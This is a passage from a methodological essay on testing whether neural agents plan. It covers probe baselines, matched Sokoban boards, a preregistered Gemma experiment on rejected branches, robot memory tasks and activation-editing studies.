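The 66.49% after the reasoning raises another difficulty. By then the model has usually chosen its move, as the paper notes, and has written about it in text that is part of the visible state. A fair baseline would therefore use the model's reasoning as well as the grid, and it might well predict the next move better than the decoder does.

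The researchers ran one control on the decoder, which was to vary its size. They argued that if it were solving the maze by itself, larger decoders should consistently do better. Instead, the two-layer decoder beat the four-layer one after the reasoning, and even a one-layer decoder got the first move right about half the time. This is some evidence that the decoder was not solving the maze itself, though with only 3,000 training routes a larger decoder might also do worse because it overfits. The control doesn't show how much the grid alone reveals, and the paper reports no predictor trained on the grid. The researchers also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped start and goal, but they did this to test the agent's behaviour, not the decoder.

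They also tried activation patching between pairs of 7×7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved so that no move was optimal in both. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while patching all layers at once always changed it. In 144 control cases where the right move was the same on both grids, the model's move stayed the same, which shows that the patches did not simply break the model. But the patches carried over the content of a different grid, so a change of move shows that the model uses information about the grid, which was not in dispute. The paper calls the causal link between representation and behaviour an open challenge.

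The decoded sequence may also not be a plan that the model carries out, because the model reasons afresh about a new grid before picking its fifth move. At best, it works out the same route again each time.

### Forced moves and forks

Even with a good state-only baseline, an average over all boards can hide the result that matters. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 boards, 700 have only one sensible move, and the other 300 are forks, where two routes look equally good. Researchers train a state-only predictor and an activation probe to predict the agent's move.

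| Predictor | 700 forced boards | 300 forks | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 95% (665 right) | 50% (150 right) | 81.5% |
| Activations | 97% (679 right) | 60% (180 right) | 85.9% |

The activation probe and the state-only predictor both score far above the 25% chance level, even though the state-only predictor does no better than a coin toss at the forks. The probe's overall gain over the state-only predictor is 4.4 points, but that figure mostly reflects how many forks the test happened to include. With 950 forced boards and 50 forks, the state-only predictor would score 92.8% and the probe 95.2%, so the gain would shrink to 2.4 points even though neither predictor had changed.

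The 10-point gain at the forks is more informative than the 2-point gain on the forced boards. On the forced boards, a probe can do well by recognising the only sensible move, and its small advantage over the state-only predictor may just mean that the walls are easier to decode from the activations. At the forks, the visible state doesn't help predict the agent's move, so the probe must be using other information in the activations.

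The result is also less reliable when there are few forks. With 300 forks, each of the two scores has a standard error of just under 3 points, so a gain of 10 points is unlikely to be luck. With 30, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the same gain could easily be luck. Researchers should also decide which boards are forks before they see any scores, for example by having a solver list all the shortest solutions. If they choose the boards where the baseline failed, almost any other predictor will seem to improve on it.

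Whether a state counts as a fork depends on the predictor. For example, the agent might tend to pass obstacles on the left when both ways are equally long. A better state-only predictor would learn this tendency and might also score 60%, in which case the 10-point gain would disappear.

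## Building test situations where the state alone does not give the answer

Ordinary levels contain forks only by chance, so researchers can instead build matched pairs of boards. The two boards in a pair call for different plans but share the agent's next move and other cues that might reveal the plan. A probe that relies on one of these shared cues will make the same prediction for both boards and be wrong about one of them.

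### A matched pair in Sokoban

The two boards below are such a pair. The player is @, the box is $, the target is T, walls are # and floor squares are dots. The edge of the board also acts as a wall.

```
Board 1       Board 2

########      ########
##...#..      ##...#..
##......      ##...#..
@..$###T      @..$###T
##...#..      ##......
##...#..      ##...#..
########      ########
########      ########
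```

The wall to the right of the box stops the player from pushing it straight to the target. The box has to go around, through a gap above the wall on board 1 and through a gap below it on board 2. The shortest solution takes 14 moves on either board and starts with two moves right. The player then steps down on board 1 to get underneath the box and push it up, or steps up on board 2 to get above the box and push it down. So even before the player has moved, the correct box push direction for the box's square is UP on board 1 and DOWN on board 2.

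The player, box and target are in the same places on both boards, and the boards have the same number of walls. The gap is two columns to the right of the box, so the eight squares around the box also match. A predictor given only these features can't be right about both boards.

No matched pair of boards rules out every state-only predictor. The board is the agent's only information at the start of a level, so the agent can choose different routes only if the boards differ. A predictor that is given the whole board can use that difference to be right about both boards, for example if it has learned that boxes go towards the side with the gap. A matched pair can still rule out particular shortcuts, which the researcher has to name.

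To make the test more convincing, researchers should train the probe only on ordinary levels, so that it can't learn the pattern behind the pairs. The agent should solve both boards, since otherwise there may be no correct plan to find. Researchers should also include pairs in which the moved wall doesn't affect the route. If the probe's answer changes there too, the probe is responding to moved walls in general. The pair above has one box for simplicity, but a level for the DRC would need three more boxes and three more targets, in the same places on both boards.

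### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues built several kinds of altered Sokoban levels by hand so that the box routes their probes decoded would be easy to see. They drew the routes decoded at each step.

In some levels, the researchers added a wall partway through the episode to block an obvious route between a box and a target, and the decoded route changed to avoid it. In other levels, they removed walls to open up a better route. They count the results in both cases as examples of the agent planning. The decoded routes still connected boxes to targets in levels with five or six of each, although the agent had trained only on levels with four.

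Some levels had boxes, targets and walls but no player to push the boxes. The probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels, the network formed a route but many steps later no longer represented any route, which Bush and colleagues call an unexplained curiosity.

The added wall comes closest to a matched pair, because the boards before and after the change differ in one square. A habit such as pushing each box along the shortest line to the nearest target, regardless of walls, would have produced the same decoded route on both boards. The examples therefore show that the decoded route can depend on whether the way is clear.

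The levels without a player are harder to interpret. No box ever moves in them, so the correct label for every square is NEVER, and every arrow the probes decode is a false prediction. Bush and colleagues take the arrows as evidence of a search procedure that tries to connect boxes to targets wherever it finds them. Such a procedure would explain the arrows, but so could the layout. The probes learned from levels in which layouts of boxes and targets went together with pushes, and any layout features they rely on are still present when the player is missing. The result therefore shows that the probes respond to something other than the agent's upcoming actions, but not whether that is a route or the layout.

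All of this evidence is qualitative. Bush and colleagues show five examples of levels with no player and five of levels with extra boxes. They don't report how often the decoded route failed to adapt, or what a probe on the raw board would have shown. The examples show that the network can do these things in levels unlike its training levels, but not how often it does. To measure that, one could add a blocking wall to a few hundred boards and a harmless wall to a few hundred matching ones, and count how often the decoded route changes in each group.

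### The branch a language model does not take

In a single-author preprint, Sion ran a quantitative test of this kind on a language model. Early versions of the experiment still allowed several shortcuts, and how they were discovered is at least as useful as the final result.

In 2007, Johnson and Redish reported that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus represented successive positions ahead along one path and then sometimes along the other. This led Sion to ask whether a language model's activations similarly represent the path it is about to reject. The rejected path is a good test case because it never shows up in the model's behaviour, so a probe can't succeed merely by predicting what the model will do.

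Each test world is a small graph described in the prompt. The first step is a choice between A and B, and each choice leads into its own branch, which ends in a reward. Rules determine which state follows which within a branch. The prompt lists these rules one by one, in no helpful order, and never gives a complete path. The model must answer with a single letter, A or B, to name the first step towards the larger reward.

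Sion originally planned to decode the last state of the rejected branch. But in all 300 pilot worlds, that state had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it from the lowest number alone. Sion switched to the second state on that branch, in graphs with four-step branches.

If a model can't do the task, failing to find a path in its activations means little. Sion dropped three models that chose correctly only 55% to 61% of the time in the simplest graphs, where guessing gets 50%. Google's Gemma-4-31B got 60 out of 60 right in the simplest graphs and 48 out of 60 in the four-step ones.

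The probe used the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. It had to pick the right state out of six candidates by giving each a score:

s(c | z) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

Here z is the vector of activations, e(c) is a vector representing candidate c, and U and V are learned matrices. The probe turns z into a query and e(c) into a key, then chooses the candidate whose key best matches the query. Sion set e(c) to the vector Gemma uses for the candidate's label before processing any context. These keys could not contain information about the graph, so any such information had to come from the query.

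Each pair of test worlds had the same correct choice but different states on the rejected branch, and the probe scored a point only if it was right about both worlds. Guessing independently among six candidates in each world would succeed on average in 1 pair out of 36, a score of about 0.028.

Sion preregistered the test, fixing the probe, the baselines and the pass mark before opening the test data. The test used the 293 pairs of new worlds in which Gemma had chosen correctly in both worlds. To pass, the probe had to clearly beat four baselines. It got both answers right in 2.0% of the pairs, slightly below the rate for random guessing. The best baseline got 19.5%, using only seven simple features of the prompt's text and Gemma's actual answer, without activations or path tracing.

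The probe therefore failed. The baseline scored seven times the rate for random guessing. If the probe had scored 0.15, it would have looked like a discovery when compared only with chance, even though the text would still have been the better predictor.

### Finding the rejected state by elimination

Sion then looked for the cause of the failure, using the development data rather than the test data. The probe could identify almost nothing, not even the first state on the branch that Gemma chose, although the prompt states which action leads there. Simple linear probes on the same model read Gemma's choice with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 and the difference between the two rewards with an accuracy of about 0.93. The original probe failed because its keys came from outside the context, so it couldn't connect arbitrary state names with their roles in the graph.

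Sion built a new probe using the activations that Gemma computes when it reads each label in the prompt. The probe found the first state on the chosen branch about 96% of the time. In 68.8% of the pairs, it also found the state on the rejected branch in both worlds.

A probe could decode the rejected state even if the model did not represent it. Each graph has only two states at the second level, one on the chosen branch and one on the rejected branch, so a probe that identifies the chosen one can get the rejected one by elimination. Sion built a control that did this by predicting the second state on the chosen branch and then naming the other candidate. It was right about both worlds in 0.818 of the pairs, more than the probe that predicted the rejected state directly.

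This means we can't tell from the score whether a model represents both paths or only the one it takes, though it doesn't prove that the direct probe used elimination. Testing more worlds would not have helped, because elimination works in every world. Sion cancelled a new preregistered test after writing its protocol.

The same problem arises in Sokoban. Suppose a box can take one of two routes around an obstacle, and a probe is meant to decode the route that the agent considered and rejected. If the probe can decode the route the agent will take, it can identify the other by elimination. This problem particularly affects evidence that an agent searches, in the sense of comparing several plans, because that evidence depends on the plans the agent didn't choose.

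### Pairs that block elimination

For the next design, Sion added a fork to the rejected branch. The branch's first state leads to two others, which start chains of equal length. One chain reaches a reward and the other is a dead end. In the paired world, the reward is on the other chain. The probe has to predict which of the two states leads to the reward, and knowing the chosen branch no longer helps because that branch is the same in both worlds.

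In the first version of this design, counting labels was still enough to find the answer. The dead-end chains were too short, so their labels occurred less often in the prompt. Sion made these chains longer to even out the counts.

The keys were another possible leak, since Gemma's activations for a label may already reflect earlier text about the graph. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at one position can't depend on anything later. Sion therefore used "late pairs", in which the rules that differ between the two worlds come after the candidate labels. The keys must then be the same in both worlds, and they were bit-for-bit identical in the 1,000 pairs checked.

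We can now say exactly how well a shortcut could do. Call the two worlds W and W′ and the two candidates X and Y. The right answer is X in W and Y in W′. Suppose a decoder g sees only the model's choice, the two candidates and their keys. All of these are the same in both worlds, so g must give the same answer in both:

g(W) = g(W′)

The correct answer is X in W and Y in W′, but g gives the same answer in both, so it is right in at most one of them. Its accuracy over a set of such pairs therefore can't exceed 1/2.

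Randomizing g's answer doesn't help either. If g answers X with probability q and Y with probability 1 − q, then q is the same in both worlds. So g is right with probability q in W and 1 − q in W′, which again averages to 1/2.

The same argument applies to the two Sokoban boards. Any predictor whose only input is the box and its eight neighbours gets at most half of such boards right, regardless of its size or training time. A weak baseline gives less assurance, because the researcher may simply have trained it badly. But the limit holds only for predictors whose whole input is the same for both members of the pair. Gemma's activations just before its answer depend on the rules that differ, so the limit does not apply to a probe on them. If such a probe beats 1/2, the activations encode the difference between the worlds in some form. This could be a path that the model traced forwards, one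 it traced back from the reward, or some other product of the changed text.

### Two right answers are not a one-in-four chance

In the repaired design, the probe chooses between two candidates in each world. Sion originally planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.25. That figure comes from multiplying 1/2 by 1/2, which is valid only if being right in one world is independent of being right in the other. In a matched pair, the two are often dependent.

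A probe may detect that the two worlds differ without detecting which answer belongs to which world. If it always answers X in one world and Y in the other, but assigns them at random, it is right about both worlds half the time and wrong about both half the time. Its paired success rate is then 0.50, twice the supposed chance level of 0.25, even though it has decoded nothing about the rejected branch. A probe that always gives the same answer in both worlds has a paired success rate of zero.

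In general, let R and R′ be 1 if the probe is right in W and W′ respectively, and 0 otherwise. If it is right half the time in each world, then

P(both right) = E[R·R′] = 1/4 + Cov(R, R′)

The covariance can range from −1/4 to 1/4, so an uninformative probe's paired success rate can range from 0 to 1/2. When Sion simulated the probe that always gives opposite answers, every simulated experiment met the original rule's criterion for a discovery.

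The accuracy per world doesn't have this flaw, because it averages 1/2 for an uninformative probe however its two answers are related. Sion therefore switched to this measure before recording the new activations, and tested it with random sign flips. For each family of related worlds, the test computes the difference between the probe's accuracy and 1/2. If the probe is uninformative, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. So the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as high as the real one. This rule gave false alarms in 2.5% of 5,000 simulated experiments with independent answers and 2.2% of 5,000 with opposite answers, close to the intended 2.5%.

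### What the repaired test found

After the blind probe of the first experiment, Sion also required positive controls, which are things a probe must be able to find before its failures count as evidence. In the first round, the probe had to pick the first state on the chosen branch out of twelve candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80, but its accuracy was only 0.399. On the rejected branch its accuracy was 0.479, close to chance, but Sion classified this result as inconclusive because the probe had failed its control.

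More training data and a better layer solved the problem. The table shows the results on families that were not in the new probe's training data.

| What the probe had to find | Keys | Accuracy | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, out of 12 (control) | free to differ | 0.886 | 174 |
| Which continuation leads to the reward, chosen branch (control) | free to differ | 0.756 | up to 174 |
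| Which continuation leads to the reward, rejected branch | identical | 0.521 | 141 |
| Which continuation leads to the reward, rejected branch | free to differ | 0.703 | 118 |
| Which continuation leads to the reward, chosen branch | identical | 0.712 | 26 |

When the keys were identical, the probe did not do significantly better than chance on the rejected branch (p = 0.18). When the rules that differ came before the candidate labels, so that the keys could reflect them, its accuracy rose to 0.703. A decoder given only the keys reached 0.445, and the best control without access to the individual query reached 0.517. The probe therefore seems to have needed both the query and the keys, though Sion made this comparison after seeing the main results.

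In the last row of the table, the probe succeeded on the chosen branch even with identical keys. This suggests that Gemma represents the path it takes and not the other one. But the row comes from 26 families that Sion picked after the fact, and the result has not yet been confirmed on new data.

The positive controls are also easier than the test itself. In both of them, the keys could carry information about the graph. In the earlier experiments, a control given only Gemma's choice and the keys sometimes identified the first state on the chosen branch perfectly. A probe could therefore pass the positive controls by using information from the keys that is not available in the test. The 26 families provide the only control with identical keys, and they are too few to be conclusive.

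The null result also doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the rejected branch. The information might sit at another position in the prompt, in another layer, or in a form that this kind of probe can't decode. It might also be only weakly present, since the 95% interval for accuracy on the rejected branch, 0.480 to 0.557, is consistent with a small effect. Sion estimated that even a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the observed one, and decided against running it.

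The information might also be missing at that point because the model discarded it after working out both branches. To choose between A and B, Gemma needs to represent which branch leads to the larger reward, but not which of two continuations led to the smaller one. A model could trace both branches in full and keep only the two totals, in which case the probe would find nothing.

All of these results come from one model on one artificial task. They include only worlds in which the model chose correctly, which excluded about 27% of worlds in the repaired design.

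### Scenes that look the same

Two matched boards always differ visibly, and some predictor could use that difference. Researchers can remove it by keeping the scene the same and changing what happened earlier. If the right action then depends on the earlier events, a predictor given only the present scene cannot determine that action.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chameleon*, built three tasks of this kind for a robot arm. In one, a person hides a cube under one of three identical cups and shuffles them, and the robot has to pick the right cup. In another, a person puts down a plate among similar ones and the robot has to clean that plate. In the last, the robot adds three seasonings in sequence and returns each to its place, so that the table looks the same after every step. If z stands for the hidden fact (the cube's location, for instance), O(z) for what the robot sees when it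 has to decide and a*(z) for the correct action, then the tasks aim for

O(z) ≈ O(z′) but a*(z) ≠ a*(z′)

The training demonstrations contained each value of z equally often, so that the robot couldn't profit from a favourite cup.

To check whether the current scene alone revealed z, Guo and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict z from the network's encoding of the current input and another to predict it from the network's memory state. In the shell game, the probe on the current input was right 46.7% of the time, where chance is 33.3%, but with only 30 test cases the difference could be luck. In the seasoning task, it was right 37.4% of the time over 270 test cases, where the paper puts chance at 3.7%, so the table evidently looked slightly different after different steps. The probe on the memory state did much better in both tasks, at 83.3% and 98.5%, though its result in the seasoning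 task should be compared with 37.4% rather than with chance.

Guo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict future actions from the network's working state, the part that controls the arm. At time steps around the moment of decision, the probe predicts which cup or plate the arm will go to, or which seasoning step comes next. They compared it with two baseline probes. One reads the network's store of past events instead. The other reads the working state of a network trained without the extra objective that rewards this state for predicting the information that will guide the robot's control a little later. In the two comparisons for which they give figures, the probe on the full network reached a set accuracy 17 and 10 time steps earlier than the probe on the network trained without this objective.

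They take this as evidence that the working state is "prospective". But the network could also be remembering the past cue. A robot that has seen where the cube went and kept track of that cup has "left" stored as the cube's location. When the robot later reaches for the left cup, the probe's label for the future action is also "left". A probe that finds the remembered location therefore predicts the action perfectly, as long as the robot acts on what it remembers. The patrolling agent in the corridor was a simpler case of this.

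The baselines don't remove this difficulty. If the target can be decoded from the working state earlier than from the store of past events, the network may have turned its memory into a more readable form without deciding on any movements. The network without the extra objective also completed fewer tasks, 52.8% on average compared with 71.3% for the full network, so its memory may just be less reliable.

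In the seasoning task, Guo and colleagues also edited the robot's memory. When they replaced the relevant stored event with one from a different episode, the robot's choice matched the replacement 87% of the time. When they deleted the relevant event, the accuracy of its choices fell from 93% to 40%, while deleting the irrelevant ones left it at 90%. The robot clearly uses its memory, but these results don't show that the memory contains a plan, because a record of which seasonings the robot has already added would produce all of them.

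To tell a memory from a plan, researchers would need situations in which the same memory leads to different actions. In the shell game, a light could come on after the shuffle, with green meaning "take the cup with the cube" and red meaning "take the cup to its left", or the rightmost cup if the cube is under the leftmost. Researchers could then compare pairs of episodes in which the cube is in the same place but the lights differ. A probe that decodes only the cube's location would predict the same cup in both episodes, so it would be right in at most one of them. If a probe predicted the correct cup under both lights, it would have decoded something closer to an intention. That would still be only a destination, since the agent could work out the arm's movements one at a time.

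## Editing the plan: the Sokoban experiments

A probe can decode the right plan across every matched pair even if the network never acts on the information the probe decodes. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can remove it or replace it with different information.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier could find the property. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at filling in missing words, and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it.

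Replacing part of a plan is a test that is harder to pass by accident than erasing it, because we can predict a specific change in behavior and not just that something will change. If we erase a move from the searcher's stored route in the corridor, the searcher may stop, wander or crash, but so may a program that kept something quite different in that part of its memory. If we replace the move with "left", the searcher should turn left at that particular step, which a merely damaged program would rarely do.

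How much harder depends on what other routes the agent could take. If there are only two routes to the goal, an edit that disrupts one may send a competent agent down the other, regardless of the edit's content.

### A short route and a long one

Bush and colleagues built levels with exactly two ways to the goal. In their "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In their "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes already stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. By default, the agent takes the short option, and the edits were meant to make it take the long one.

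The edits use the weight vectors of the 1×1 probes. If g stands for the 32 activations at a square and w_k for the probe's vector for class k, the edit is

g′ = g + w_k

In an Agent-Shortcut level, the researchers add the NEVER vector for the agent's approach direction to every square of the short path, and a direction vector, such as DOWN, to the first square of the long path. In a Box-Shortcut level, they do the same with the vectors for box pushes, but add the direction vector to the square where the box starts.

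They repeat the NEVER part at every step of the game, but stop adding the direction vector once the agent has stepped onto the chosen square or pushed the box off it. They don't edit the rest of the long route, so the agent has to complete it unaided. An edit counts as a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route, which excludes edits that send the agent that way but leave it unable to solve the level.

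The 200 levels of each type were made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs, so the results cover fewer than 200 distinct situations. As a control edit, Bush and colleagues added vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length as the trained probes' vectors. They ran everything with five trained and five random probes. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with one standard deviation across the five probes.

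| Layer | Agent routes, trained | Agent routes, random | Box routes, trained | Box routes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (±0.5) | 33.7 (±32.7) | 56.2 (±1.4) | 31.5 (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (±1.9) | 29.8 (±36.8) | 72.7 (±1.1) | 30.9 (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (±0.0) | 27.8 (±37.9) | 80.6 (±2.4) | 4.1 (±5.4) |

The trained vectors succeeded more often than the random ones at every layer and for both kinds of route. The weakest result was for box routes at layer 1, where the trained vectors succeeded in 56.2% of levels and the random ones in 31.5%. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probe also decodes the long route from the edited network a few steps later.

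### Why some random vectors worked

The random controls vary widely. For agent routes at layer 3, the five random probes have an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. These figures imply that at least one of the probes, despite encoding nothing about Sokoban, sent the agent the long way in about 69% of the levels or more. (The largest of several non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum.)

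Bush and colleagues don't explain this, but the design of the levels suggests a possible cause. They add the random stand-in for NEVER to every square of the short path at every step. If it disturbs the network enough to keep the agent off that path, only the long one is left. Some random vectors may also point partly in the direction of the true NEVER vector and others away from it, which would explain why some random probes worked well and others hardly at all.

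Five random probes are too few to show how common such lucky vectors are. Each random probe supplies the same vectors in all 200 levels, so testing on more levels doesn't make up for the small number of probes. A trained probe that was no better than a random one would still have a one-in-six chance of beating all five. Testing a hundred random probes would have taken little more effort and settled the question. The five trained probes don't help much either, because they learned from the same data and probably ended up with nearly the same weights, which is why their success rates differ so little.

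For box routes at layer 3, the five random probes averaged 4.1% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so none of them can have succeeded in more than about 15% of levels, compared with 80.6% for the trained probes. This is the best evidence in the table that the content of the edit mattered. At layer 1, the published figures don't rule out a random probe that did as well as the trained ones.

### Changing fewer squares, and making the agent play better

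Since most of the edit serves to block the short route, Bush and colleagues also tried the direction vectors alone, without the NEVER vectors. This is a better test of whether one can write in a plan, because nothing blocks the short route. The edits became less successful in both kinds of level, but the drop was much larger for agent routes than for box routes. The researchers infer that the agent plans its own path mainly by avoiding certain squares, and uses a different mechanism for the boxes.

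The researchers also multiplied the vectors by a strength α and placed direction vectors on up to three squares of the long route. Edits failed if they were too weak to change what the network represented, or so strong that they pushed the activations far outside their normal range. Placing vectors on more squares helped when α was low but did harm when it was high.

All of these edits make the agent play worse. The researchers also tried to make it play better. They built 200 "Cutoff" levels for this, in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. If the agent starts by pushing the first box onto its target, that box blocks the corridor and the agent can never finish the level. Without thinking steps, the agent solves none of these levels.

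One edit changed the plan so that the agent would enter the corridor by stepping onto the target square at its mouth. Another changed it so that the agent would push the first box out of the way. Either edit could get the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed, though not at every layer. At layer 2, the edit to the agent's path worked very well, while the edit to the box's route did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the edit to the box's route worked much better than the edit to the agent's path.

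The edit to the agent's path is especially informative because it contains nothing about the box, yet the agent then moved the box aside, which it must do to walk through that square. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects a conflict between two parts of its plan at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. The edit might instead work only by delaying the agent, since extra time helps in these levels. Random vectors of the same length should also cause delays, so comparing the edit with them helps rule out this explanation.

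### The best layer to read is not always the best layer to edit

The probes decoded box directions with a macro F1 of 0.87 at both layer 1 and layer 3. But the edits succeeded in 56.2% of Box-Shortcut levels at layer 1 and 80.6% at layer 3. At layer 2, where the probes did best, the edits succeeded in 72.7%.

Bush and colleagues found larger mismatches in other agents. In a nine-layer DRC that runs only once per move, box routes were much easier to change at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. In a ResNet, a network without memory that passes activations through 24 blocks in sequence, edits worked very well at the first block, even though probes read both kinds of direction better in later blocks. The researchers guess that the ResNet forms a rough plan early and then refines it, so a change to the rough plan carries through to the final one.

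Some of these differences may come from the strength of the edit. The same vector is a smaller change at a layer with larger activations. For the nine-layer DRC and the ResNet, the researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by four before the edits worked.

### The smallest edit that reaches a target

Taufeeque and colleagues adjusted the size of the edit to each case. Let h be the activations, p the probe's vector for the wanted class, and h·p the probe's score for that class. They chose the new activations h′ closest to h that score at least α, which here is a target score rather than a multiplier.

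The shortest way to raise the score is to move in the direction of p, so h′ = h + λp for some number λ. The new score is then h·p + λ‖p‖², where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of p's entries. Setting this equal to α gives λ = (α − h·p) / ‖p‖². If the score already exceeds α, no change is needed. So the rule is

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

For example, take h = (1, 2), p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The current score is 3 + 8 = 11, and ‖p‖² is 25, so λ = (30 − 11)/25 = 0.76. The edited activations are (1 + 2.28, 2 + 3.04) = (3.28, 5.04), and their score is 30. Bush and colleagues' rule adds p without scaling it, which gives (4, 6) and a score of 36.

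In this example adding p overshoots, but it can also fall far short, because it raises the score by ‖p‖², here 25, whatever the starting score. Suppose the network strongly represents something else at the square, with h = (−10, −5) and a score of −50. Adding p gives (−7, −1) and a score of −25, still well below zero. The minimal edit moves h more than three times as far, to (−0.4, 7.8), and again reaches 30.

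For direction labels, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other classes to 0 so that the old direction doesn't compete with the new one. They say they needed this more precise method to see any causal effect on difficult levels, but they don't give figures for the simpler rule.

### Four readable labels, one of them strongly causal

They tested their edits on the hard levels of Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated Sokoban puzzles. They had trained the agent themselves, using the same DRC design. They trained probes for the directions in which the agent and the boxes would move and for five other labels, and they report causal effects for two of the five. "Next box" marks the box that the agent will move next, and "next target" marks the target that will receive a box next.

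A probe's causal effect is the share of cases in which an edit based on it changed the agent's action as intended. Taufeeque and colleagues tried several values of α for each probe and report the one that worked best. In the table, all figures except α are percentages or F1 scores out of 100. The last column is calculated from the average effect and is not in their paper.

| Probe | F1 | α | Average effect | Best case | Three independent tries |
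|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 30 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 10 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 40 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 30 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

This is the clearest case so far in which a label is easy to decode but edits based on it do little. The probe for the next box has an F1 of 74.2, only 12 points below the probe for box directions, but edits based on it have an average effect one ninth as large. Different networks can't explain the gap, because all four probes read the same agent, and the editing method was also the same. From the F1 scores alone, a reader would have concluded that the agent represents its choice of next box, but couldn't have known that editing this choice hardly changes what the agent does.

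The low effects don't prove that the network makes no use of these labels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square of the box, target or agent, and they point out that the activations for other squares still contradicted the edit. But the same was true when they edited box directions, and those edits worked about half the time.

The table has no random control, which makes the 49.3% harder to judge. An edit that scrambled the agent's choice among four moves would produce the intended move 25% of the time. The box edits did about twice as well. The edits to the agent's direction did much worse than 25%, so at the strength used they can't have been scrambling its moves either. Most of them must have left the agent's moves unchanged.

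### Is the best-case measure fair?

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box edits seemed to work only if they didn't lead to an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent wouldn't push a box against a wall if the box would later have to come off that wall to reach the target. It seems unfair to count such a failure against the edit, because an agent that checks its plans should reject one that leads to deadlock. So for the best-case measure, they tried all three alternative directions each time and counted a success if any of them worked without causing a deadlock.

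The trouble is that three attempts will raise any success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of the three succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)³

For agent directions, q is 0.071 and the formula gives 19.8%, close to the reported best case of 20.7%. For the next box and the next target, the formula is also within one percentage point of the reported figure, so the increase for these three probes is about what chance would produce. For box directions, the formula gives 87.0%, slightly more than the reported 82.5%. The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% therefore isn't evidence that deadlocks caused the failures, though it is compatible with that.

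The measure is fair for comparing probes, since each got the same three attempts and box directions come out far ahead either way. But the chance that a chosen edit will work is 49.3%, not 82.5%. One could test the deadlock explanation directly by using a solver to find which directions leave the level solvable and reporting the success rate for those directions alone. If the explanation is right, that rate should be close to 100%.

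### Why the two studies differ on the agent's own route

Bush and colleagues, intervening at layer 3, redirected the agent's own path onto the longer of two workable routes in 98.8% of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves to a given alternative and succeeded in 7.1% of cases. The two rates measure different things, and on a hard level many of the alternative moves would have been pointless, such as a step away from the box that the agent was about to push.

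Differences between the levels probably account for much of the gap. In an Agent-Shortcut level, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can take either without changing what it does with them. In a hard level, the next push usually requires the agent to stand on one particular square. Taufeeque and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation when they built a simple level with one box and two equally good paths. There, their agent-direction edits did determine which path the agent took. They conclude that box directions are primary and agent directions are secondary guidance. This fits the plans Bush and colleagues decoded, which had far fewer mistakes in the box routes than in the agent's own path.

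The studies also differed in how much they edited. Bush and colleagues put NEVER vectors on the whole short path and renewed them at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square. When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors, the success rate of their agent edits fell much more than that of their box edits. With smaller edits, then, their results begin to resemble those of Taufeeque and colleagues.

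The editing rule is a less likely explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues had the more precise rule and the weaker result.

The two studies may also have used different labels. Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will step onto a square. Taufeeque and colleagues say they used the same label, but they define it as the direction in which the agent leaves a square. Bush and colleagues also tried that version and found it moderately harder to decode with a 1×1 probe. If the network stores the direction of arrival, an edit aimed at the direction of departure would partly miss it.

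The two agents also differ. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for eight times as many steps, and its input is coloured pixels instead of symbols. Separating all these explanations would require running both editing rules, with both labels, on both kinds of level in a single agent.

### What the agent does when the editing stops

The searcher in the corridor follows its stored route to the end, so one change to the route is enough to alter its path. By contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they stop inserting a plan worse than the DRC's own, the agent usually forms a better plan and follows it. In one nearly empty level, they used box directions to steer the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent took a shorter route to the target.

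The effect of an edit can last when the alternatives are equally good. In the level with two equal paths, the unedited agent walked three steps to the right, came back and went left. After an edit at the first step only, it stayed on the path the researchers had chosen.

One explanation is that the agent keeps comparing its plan with others and drops it when it finds a better one, which would be evidence that it evaluates plans. But an agent that partly rebuilds its plan from the board at every step would also return to the shorter route, without comparing plans. When the two paths are equally long, rebuilding the plan wouldn't favour either, so whatever remains of the edit could determine which one the agent takes.

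Bush and colleagues' main experiment can't show whether the agent compares plans or just rebuilds its plan from the board, because they kept adding the NEVER vectors until the level ended. A better test would stop the edits after one, two or more steps in levels where the edited route is longer by a known amount. If the agent compares plans, it should abandon a much longer route sooner than a slightly longer one. If it just rebuilds its plan, the edit's effect should fade at about the same rate in both cases.

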